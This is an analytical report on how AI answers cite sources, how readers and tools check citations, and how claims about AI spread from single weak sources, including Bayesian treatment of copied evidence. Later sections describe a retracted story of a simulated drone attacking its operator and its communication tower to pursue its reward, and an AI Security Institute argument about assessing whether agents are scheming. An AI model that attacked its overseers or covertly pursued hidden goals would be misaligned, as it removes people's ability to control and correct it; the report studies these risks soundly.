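In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people got links relevant to the answer, and others got links from earlier participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance.

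Ding and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that even random links raised trust. In their analysis, including a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, and the citation being random lowered it by 0.27. The ratings varied so widely that the remaining 0.13 points could easily be due to chance. The team found the relevant links by searching Google for the finished answers, so those links weren't the answers' real sources.

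In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed Google's AI-written answers about public affairs to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links raised trust, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones. Highlighting that showed the model's level of confidence lowered trust, even when some of it marked high confidence. A company that wants people to trust its product therefore has more reason to add links than to show the model's uncertainty.

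Similarly, *Search Arena* (2025) found that users liked answers with citations irrelevant to the claim almost as much as answers with citations that supported it.

Few people check the sources that AI answers cite. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants hovered over a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had one, and hovering showed only the web address. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, so the true figure may be a little higher, and many searches aren't worth checking.

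People check references more often when they are asked to judge accuracy, but they still don't check often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine systems. The students clicked ChatGPT's references the most, with a click rate of about 12%.

### How well people check

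Readers who do check need time and the right material. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw its three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

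| Material | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from each group's acceptance rate and overall accuracy, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The AI explanation saved time but made people miss far more errors. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so an AI that was free to disagree would probably do less harm. The paragraphs worked well for simple facts, but people with the full text seemed to do best on answers that summarised several parts of an article.

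Participants only had to decide whether an answer matched the article. Nobody asked them whether the article was right.

### What each safeguard can catch

Developers have also built safeguards that work without the reader. They differ in which citation faults they can catch:

| Safeguard | Fabricated reference | Unsupported citation | Correct citation to a bad source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the link works | Usually | No | No |
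| Ranking by source reliability | No | No | Sometimes, if the source has the right label |
| Agreement between documents | No | No | Sometimes, if most documents are right |
| Checking the sentence against the passage | Yes, since there is no passage to find | Usually | No |
| Retraction lookup | No | No | Only after a retraction |
| Record linking claims to evidence | Yes | Yes, if someone checks the links | Only if it goes beyond the cited page |

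Ranking and agreement affect what the model reads, so they can't catch mistakes it makes later while writing.

Link checking is the simplest of these methods. Rao and colleagues built a link-checking tool that worked well with three models, but a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or required payment.

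### Ranking by source reliability

A formula from July 2026 ranks documents by type of source as well as by similarity to the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calculate

score = similarity × λ

where λ is a reliability value for the type of source. They chose the values by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

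Suppose that a peer-reviewed trial has since found that blue light has no effect on typing errors. With invented similarity figures, the pages from the lamp example would score like this:

| Page | Similarity | λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade newsletter, labelled as news | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Peer-reviewed trial | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Company blog | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| Wellness site, labelled as unknown | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.298 |

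On similarity alone, the trial would rank last. The formula moves it up to second, just behind the newsletter. The ranking can depend on how someone decides to label one source. If the newsletter were labelled as a blog instead, its score would fall to 0.450 and the trial would rank first.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but misleading documents filled 14 of the 50 top-five places, down only from 16. They became less common for four questions and more common for two, and at least one appeared in the top five for every question. This is a weak defence for research agents, which often adopted a false conclusion after Zhu and colleagues planted a single document.

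The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers had labelled all the misleading documents as AI-generated or user-generated. They point out that a forger could claim a more trusted label.

Reliability scores can also push good work down the rankings. The list of source types has no category for preprints, so a system might label one "unknown". Even if the preprint matched the question perfectly, it would score 0.35 and rank below any peer-reviewed paper with a similarity above 0.37. A correct preprint that rebuts a journal article could rank below papers that barely address the question. An expert's blog post making an unfashionable argument could be ranked too low in a similar way.

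Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried adjusting the values after each question, using the known right answers as feedback. The value for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995. The value for blogs stayed at 0.50 because no blog reached the top five, so if a type of source starts with a low value, that value may never rise.

The formula can favour laundered claims. When the invented eye disease moved from a preprint into a medical journal, λ would have risen from 0.35 to 0.95, nearly tripling the score for an equally good match. The formula also would not have favoured the neglected muscle-disease papers that Greenberg found, because journals had published the papers on both sides.

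### Agreement between documents

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, avoid labels by assuming that credible documents resemble one another. Like retrieval software, the method turns each document into numbers that reflect its meaning. It then imagines an ideal, true document and estimates how far each real one is from it. It does this by comparing three documents at a time:

eᵢ = ½(δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ)

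Here δ is the squared distance between two documents, and eᵢ is document i's estimated squared distance from the true one. Document i's credibility is 1/eᵢ, so documents estimated to be closer to the true one score higher.

Suppose the system retrieves the newsletter, the wellness site's copy and the peer-reviewed trial. The copy is close to the newsletter (δ = 0.1), and both are far from the trial (δ = 0.9). The newsletter's e is ½(0.1 + 0.9 − 0.9) = 0.05, which gives it a credibility of 20, and the copy gets the same score. The trial's e is ½(0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1) = 0.85, which gives it a credibility of 1.2. The newsletter and its copy each score 17 times as high as the trial, which is the only careful study of the three.

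This happens because the formula treats the documents' errors as independent, but a copy repeats the errors of its original. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to discount repeats, but doing so would help only if the system could recognise reworded copies.

The method often improved accuracy on standard question sets. When Adila and colleagues gave the credibility scores to the model Mistral 7B, its accuracy on one set rose from 43.0% to 50.0%. Gemma 7B's accuracy on the same set fell from 26.6% to 22.6%, although the model improved on several others.

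Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. They think this is rare and cite an analysis from 2016, before the web had many AI-written pages. In a data void, most of the results may come from one bad source.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) note in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a paper supporting a treatment and a paper refuting it can also look alike to software that compares texts by meaning, because they mention the same things. A rebuttal could even make the claim it rebuts seem more credible.

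### Checking a sentence against its passage

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether citations support an answer. A language model drafts the answer with citations. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares each sentence with the passages it cites and removes unsupported sentences. The system also extracts useful statements from each passage and checks them in the same way. The language model then combines the remaining sentences into a final answer.

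Qian and colleagues removed the check to measure what it contributed. On 948 questions answered by Llama 3 8B, the citation score fell from 77.7 to 68.9 out of 100. This score combines how often citations support the sentences they accompany with how often a citation is relevant. The accuracy of the answers barely changed, going from 41.63 to 41.59.

The citation score also depends on which model does the checking. In a smaller test, it was 80.1 with the specialised checker and 73.0 when Llama 3 8B checked its own sentences.

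Even a perfect checker of this kind would approve an accurate citation to a false paper. Suppose a chatbot cites the first preprint about bixonimania, the invented eye disease, for the figure of 1 case in 90,000 people. The preprint's passage supports the chatbot's sentence, so the citation passes. The checker has only the sentence and the passage, and neither shows that the disease doesn't exist.

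The check could even remove a useful warning. If the chatbot cited the preprint and added that the disease was probably invented, the checker might delete that comment because the passage doesn't support it. A developer can avoid this by letting the model add its own comments without a citation, but then some unsupported claims will also get through.

### Looking up retractions

A retraction lookup checks each cited paper's identifier against a list of retracted papers and warns the reader of any match. With an up-to-date list, it would have caught both retracted papers that ChatGPT recommended to McIntosh and Agrawal. Many tools could benefit from such a lookup, since even the best of those that Labenbacher and colleagues tested often mishandled retracted articles.

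But a lookup can only find a retraction that a journal has already issued, and journals can take years to issue one, as happened with Wakefield's paper. It would not flag the 1980 letter on opioid addiction, which the journal annotated instead of retracting.

A lookup limited to the cited paper also misses retractions among that paper's own sources. To catch a retracted trial inside a systematic review, the software would have to look up the review's references as well. Nor would the lookup flag an invented paper, because it would have no retraction record.

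### Records that link claims to evidence

Rasheed and colleagues propose that deep research agents keep a permanent record of the evidence for each claim. The record would connect the claim to its sources through the agent's reasoning steps, and label each source as supporting or contradicting it. They suggest four measures of whether a reader can check the report:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source.
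- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

This is a proposal, and Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an invented example instead of testing them on readers. The lamp answer would score 100% on both coverage and soundness, because each claim has a source that supports it. Contradiction transparency would be undefined, because none of the retrieved pages disagree. The record also stops at the pages the agent retrieved. By definition, nothing leads into a source, so the record cannot show that the newsletter took its figure from the blog.

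Even this limited record is hard to produce after the fact. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) tried to follow evidence from agents' searches into their drafts. The software recognised only identical web addresses and copied fragments of at least 20 characters, so it would miss a paraphrase. The researchers had also planned to match evidence by meaning, but they cancelled this after an earlier stage of the analysis settled only 172 of 288 cases (59.7%), below the 60% minimum they had set in advance.

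Even if a developer provides such a record, people may not act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interface that splits an AI answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the source papers. It also shows which claims lack support and what the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written text, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations.

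The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with ordinary citations (4.22). But they kept about as much of the AI's text in both cases, and their final versions were no further from the original with PaperTrail. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think limited time and the effort of learning the interface may explain this. They measured how much the researchers changed the text, so the result doesn't show whether the changes fixed the right errors.

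A simpler display may help. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested BLIP, a tool that shows the source text behind an AI answer. The eight users in the test said it gave the right amount of information 82% of the time. One complained that the passages from an ordinary retrieval system looked "more like a search result than provenance". Neither tool checks the source documents themselves.

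### Tracing a claim to its root source

To find out whether a source deserves trust, someone has to find where it got the claim:

1. Find the passage that makes the claim and see what it cites.
2. If it cites nothing, search for older pages with the same figure or wording.
3. Repeat this until you reach a document that reports its own evidence, or the trail ends.
4. Compare the versions for changes, such as a finding about hospital patients that has become a claim about all patients.
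5. Judge whether the original evidence is good enough, and check for a retraction.
6. Group the pages by root source, and count each group as one piece of evidence.

A claim often can't be traced to its origin, for example when a page omits its source or the claim began in a private chatbot conversation. Finding the original study doesn't settle whether it was right, but it lets the reader judge the actual evidence.

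None of the tools in these trials does all of this. The verification instruction that Zhu and colleagues gave their agents comes close, but the agents still adopted many of the false conclusions. Agents can already open pages and follow links, so a developer could probably automate much of the work. Recognising reworded claims and judging the original evidence would be harder.

Tracing a claim to its source by hand is slow. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study took 45.8 seconds to check an answer against a full article. At that speed, tracing forty citations back through three documents each would take about an hour and a half. This is probably a low estimate, because the participants already had the right article open and it was written for the general public.

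Scientific claims can take much longer to check. Rasheed and colleagues describe an evaluation of The AI Scientist, an automated research system that had reported an improvement in training efficiency even though training had used more computation. The evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to find out what had happened, which took almost as much effort as doing the research themselves. Greenberg had to map 242 papers to trace a single belief about a muscle disease.

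Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking a report should take far less effort than producing it. Tracing every citation by hand does not meet this standard, because an agent can write the report in tens of minutes. A reader who traces only the three or four claims that a decision depends on might need about ten minutes if the sources are short and easy to find.

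## Claims about AI that rested on one weak source

Claims about AI safety often originate in documents that no journal has reviewed. Researchers publish much of their alignment work as preprints, or as posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. AI companies publish their findings in blog posts, risk reports and system cards (documents describing how a developer tested a new model). Some of this research later goes through peer review at a conference or journal, but people can cite it from the day it appears.

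There are good reasons to publish this way. Developers replace their models every few months, so a finding can be out of date before a journal prints it. Forum readers also do some of a reviewer's work in public. In 2026 Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, posted an analysis of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Kwa argued that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is the bottleneck. A commenter said this seemed to assume that other work had taken half the researchers' time and that output needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. On those assumptions, even instant coding could at most double output.

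A note near the top of Kwa's post also said that the conclusion was Kwa's own, that others at METR disagreed, and that the maths was "checked by Claude but not a second human". But a retrieval system could easily copy the conclusion into a model's input and leave out the note, as happened with the employee's doubts in the lamp example.

Tracking corrections is a bigger weakness, because forums and company websites have no common equivalent of the retraction lists that cover journals. If an author edited or deleted a post, or a company replaced a report with a new version, a retraction lookup would not find the change.

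### A preprint that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint on arXiv called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described what happened when a US company with more than 1,000 researchers started using an AI tool. According to The Decoder's summary, teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and came up with 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

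Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* lists *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* among the outlets that covered these findings. The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for the US Congress, also referred to the preprint, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. These outlets and institutions all relied on one student's data from a single company.

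Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the preprint, came to doubt the research and told the university. MIT held a confidential review in early February 2025 but made no public statement until 16 May. On 27 March, when outsiders could not have known about the review, the Congressional Research Service published a report on AI and work.

MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", so readers shouldn't rely on the 44% figure. The statement doesn't explain what was wrong with the data, because privacy law and MIT policy prevented the university from disclosing the outcome of the review.

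MIT also had trouble getting the preprint marked as withdrawn. It understood that only an author could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, and Toner-Rodgers had not done so when told to, so MIT wrote to arXiv itself. A journal's editors can retract an article without the author's consent, but no journal had published this one. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking out because the paper was already "discussed extensively in the literature on AI and science".

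The correction reached many people who follow AI news. The Decoder, for example, had written about the original findings and then reported that MIT had disowned them. But a correction doesn't automatically appear in the documents that cite a paper. Someone who reads the 44% figure in a policy briefing from early 2025 has no reason to suspect it unless the publisher has since added a warning.

### A joke reply to Apple's paper

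In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models (language models that work through a problem at length before answering). The models did well on small logic puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who can be left with whom.

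Lawsen (2025) soon replied on arXiv with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, dated 10 June, arguing that the models could reason but had no room to write out such long answers. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple had marked the models as failing some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the reply's writing.

The argument about room depended on how many tokens, or fragments of text, a solution needs. The original version assumed that a model writes out the list of moves again at every step, which gives roughly

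T = 5 × (2ⁿ)²

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model would run out of room at six or seven disks, not far from where most of them had failed. But commenters objected that models write out the list only once. The revised version therefore uses

T = 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) + C

where C covers the setup and formatting. On this formula, twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens, which is well within the limit, and most of the models had failed before reaching nine. Lawsen acknowledged the mismatch and suggested instead that the models chose to stop early, but left the overall conclusion unchanged. In a footnote, Lawsen adds that the mistaken assumption came from a human reader and that Claude's own draft had not made it.

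The reply went viral as a serious rebuttal, and Lawsen then explained that it had been a joke. In a passage quoted by Kellogg (2025), Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" and recalls a researcher saying that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about that quality. The Decoder and the AI critic Gary Marcus both reported the explanation, and Marcus complained that people were still sharing the reply as if it were real (*Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*).

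However, the correction didn't reach the root source. The revised version fixes the formula but doesn't mention that the reply began as a joke, so even a reader who followed a citation back to it would not find out.

Researchers kept citing the reply as a serious contribution. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, name Lawsen as the leader of the models' defenders. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, cite the reply for a version of the old formula that includes the square. A few lines later, they credit the same curve to Apple's paper, so an estimate that started in a joke now appeared to come from a well-known company's research team. The error did little harm here because Su and colleagues ran the puzzle themselves. None of the models' answers were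 cut off, so they concluded that a lack of room was not the main problem.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the reply's arguments, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran ten Tower of Hanoi trials for each number of disks, asking for a few moves at a time so that answer length couldn't be the obstacle. The model still started to struggle at around eight disks, which suggests that answer length was only part of the explanation.

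The reply was right that River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the model only on solvable versions, it solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four.

Saying that the reply was a joke is therefore a poor correction. An AI assistant that dismissed it on those grounds would throw out a valid criticism of Apple's paper. Citing the reply as a refutation would also be a mistake, because later tests only partly supported its explanation. Neither paper is good evidence about current models, because developers have long since replaced the models they discuss.

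### A thought experiment about a drone

According to PolitiFact, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone test at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in the UK in 2023. In Hamilton's account, the drone's task was to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. After further training taught it not to do that, it attacked the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

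This is an alignment claim because the drone in the story does what its training rewarded instead of what its designers intended. The test would have been striking evidence if it had taken place.

The society published Hamilton's account in its report of the summit. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traced a screenshot in a widely shared tweet back to that report. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* recounts that the Air Force denied running any such test and that Hamilton retracted the story the next day. On 2 June the society added a notice to its report, saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military.

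This correction spread much further than the one to Lawsen's reply. Readers who follow the story back to the society's report will find the notice there. TWZ, a defence news site that had covered the story, added an update to its article, and fact-checkers published their own accounts within days. It helped that the story had a single original source, that its publisher was willing to correct it, and that the speaker retracted the claim.

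Copies made before the correction, such as a screenshot from 1 June, are still a problem because they don't contain the notice. The web address of TWZ's article also still includes the words "went full terminator in air force test", which people may see in a list of links without reading the update.

Hamilton still thinks the thought experiment is worth considering. That is reasonable, since the retraction doesn't show that a drone could never do this. But anyone who argues that a drone might behave this way needs other evidence.

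### What AI assistants say about these claims

There is no known test of whether AI assistants now repeat these three claims or give the corrections, and no known controlled experiment in which researchers planted a false alignment claim and counted how many assistants adopted it. The three cases show that claims about AI are vulnerable to citation laundering, but not how often it happens. They are also unusual, because somebody exposed the problem and the press reported it.

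The tests on other subjects suggest that the wording of the question will matter. ChatGPT traced the hot-dog claim to a single misleading source once the BBC had explained the trick, and all three of these claims have prominent corrections that a search could find. An assistant would therefore probably do well if asked whether the drone story was true. It might do worse if asked how much AI speeds up scientific discovery, because a search could return a document that gives the 44% figure without the preprint's title, and nothing in the question would lead the assistant to look for MIT's statement.

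A researcher could test this without planting anything, by collecting claims about AI that have a dated public correction and asking an assistant about each one by name, as part of a general question, and in a question that assumes the claim is true. The test should also include sound findings from the same forums and preprint servers, because an assistant could get a perfect score on the false claims by dismissing everything that no journal has reviewed.

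Researchers would do better to plant test claims in a closed collection of documents than on the public web, because so few people have published on some alignment questions that one convincing fake could become a leading source.

### Evidence that only the developer can see

Outsiders could examine Apple's puzzles, and the Air Force could say whether it had run a test. But for many claims about the safety of an AI system, the developer is the only root source. For example, only the company has records of how its staff use an unreleased model or what its internal monitoring has found. An outside evaluator can see some of this evidence if the company agrees, but readers usually see less.

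The best recent example concerns how fast AI is improving, which matters to judgements about safety although it isn't an alignment claim. METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

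Much of the public evidence comes from a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on this score 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check that evidence. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations,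 so another team might have reached a different conclusion from it.

An earlier disagreement shows why access matters. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its central estimate as just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

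An AI assistant that quoted Anthropic's public risk report accurately would have sounded more certain than Anthropic was in private. A program that checks sentences against their sources would have approved the quotation, and readers could not have discovered the difference by opening the link. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

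METR had similar partial access for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined a claim much closer to alignment, that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts, and more non-public evidence when they asked about its arguments.

In May, METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report had relied on a survey of how staff used the company's model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited METR's own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a non-public supplement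 that included some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and on five passages missing from the public report.

Companies don't always withhold the crucial evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's study of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside their organisations. In the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment may have had more important evidence redacted because it dealt with research methods that competitors could copy.

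News of that assessment spread within hours, but without some of its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens its summary by reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. This statement omits the assessment's limit to well-specified tasks and changes the period of comparison.

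The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz kept more of the detail, including the redactions, but labels the range of 1.3 to 3 a "CI", which usually means a confidence interval (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Bot Mutiny describes the same numbers more loosely, as figures that would not surprise METR. METR's calculated confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, applies only to the benchmark score.

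An assistant that searched for Anthropic's rate of progress could easily retrieve all three accounts and find that they agree on "about twice as fast". All three took the figure from METR, which had based it largely on data that Anthropic supplied.

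## What copied evidence does to a safety assessment

Elementary probability shows how much more confident a reader should be when reports with a common source agree, as in the three accounts of METR's findings. This matters a great deal for a safety assessment, an overall judgement of how likely an AI system is to be safe, because its author must combine many pieces of evidence, several of which may share a source.

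### Five favourable reports

Suppose someone claims that a new method detects deception in language models. An evaluator initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, then finds five favourable reports. Suppose also that a test of the method comes out favourable 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so a favourable result is four times as likely if the claim is true.

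The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The evaluator starts with odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 1/9. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the reports if the claim is true ÷ probability of the reports if it is false)

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

If five groups tested the method independently, the evaluator multiplies the odds by 4 five times. Since 4⁵ = 1,024, the odds become 1,024/9, or about 114 to 1, and the probability is about 0.99.

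"Independently" means that if we already knew whether the claim was true, knowing one group's result would not help us predict another's. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same condition for adding up the votes of AI agents. Two groups that have never met can still violate this condition, for example by using the same faulty test.

Now suppose one group tested the method and four websites copied its report. Once the first report is favourable, the copies will be favourable whether or not the claim is true, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1. The evaluator multiplies by 4 only once, which gives odds of 4/9 and a probability of 0.31.

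Copying is often only partial. Suppose each later report copies the first with probability 0.9, and otherwise comes from a new test. After a favourable first report, the probability that a later one is favourable is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the claim is true

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if the claim is false

Each later report multiplies the odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.065. Together, the five reports multiply the odds by 4 × 1.065⁴, or about 5.15, which raises the probability to 0.36. The five reports provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent tests.

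Finally, suppose the root source is a planted page. Its author would publish the claim whether it was true or false, so even the first report multiplies the odds by 1. The probability stays at 0.10 no matter how many websites copy the page.

| Origin of the five reports | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent tests | 1,024 | 0.99 |
| One test, with each later report copying it 90% of the time | 5.15 | 0.36 |
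| One test and four copies | 4 | 0.31 |
| One planted page and four copies | 1 | 0.10 |

The evaluator may be unable to tell these cases apart, because each produces five favourable reports. If there is an even chance that the root source is planted, the probability that it reports favourably is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. A favourable report then raises the probability of the claim only to 0.14, again however many copies there are.

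The calculation also assumes that the decision to copy a claim doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A journalist who repeats a claim only after phoning two other laboratories does add evidence. The calculation further assumes that the evaluator would have found any unfavourable reports. If five more groups had tested the method without success and published nothing, their results would exactly cancel the five favourable ones, and the probability should still be 0.10.

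### Recognising copies without discarding evidence

To count each root source only once, an evaluator must be able to tell whether two reports share one. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives workable criteria. Two reports share a root if one reposts or paraphrases the other, if both draw on the same press release, or if both query the same dataset. They have separate roots if different people gathered the evidence first-hand, even about the same event.

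Language models don't reliably discount copied evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false claims about invented people. The small model Phi-4 called the claims true 33% of the time after one report and 96% of the time after three identical copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 11% to 59%, and reached 100% when three outlets worded the report differently. Gemini took account of a note saying that the copies came from one source, but two small models ignored it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging, since most of the models it tested partly discounted exact repetitions.

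Telling a model to count each source once can make it discard good evidence. An evaluator who mistakes five independent tests for copies will arrive at 0.31 instead of 0.99. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured this kind of mistake in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told the models how accurate the reports were and how closely their errors were related. With this information, the researchers could calculate the right probability exactly.

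Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, about 1.7 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports were copies. The researchers then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which made their answers worse than without it, when they had been almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in those cases, but better when the reports were copies.

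So a capable model can weigh related reports well if someone tells it how they are related. An assistant that searches the web rarely has that information, and software can't easily work it out from the text. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a program for removing duplicates responded strongly to the reports' wording and barely to the source of their evidence.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

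Evidence can be correlated even if nobody copies anyone. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this could undermine plans to automate alignment research. They consider a plan in which AI agents, with human help, study the next generation of agents. The research produces an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

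Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce a badly wrong assessment even if none of the agents sabotages the work. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, because people make systematic errors when they judge the results.

One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about alignment. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Another task is combining the results of different papers. Each paper may be right within its stated uncertainty, but whoever combines them will get the overall estimate wrong if they misjudge how those uncertainties are related.

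They give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no numbers, but invented ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, and each paper's result is four times as likely if it isn't. Ten independent papers would lower that chance to about one in a million.

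Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test as easily as a harmless one. Ten favourable papers are then about a tenth as likely if the agent is scheming as if it is harmless, and the risk that it is scheming is about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would not lower that risk further.

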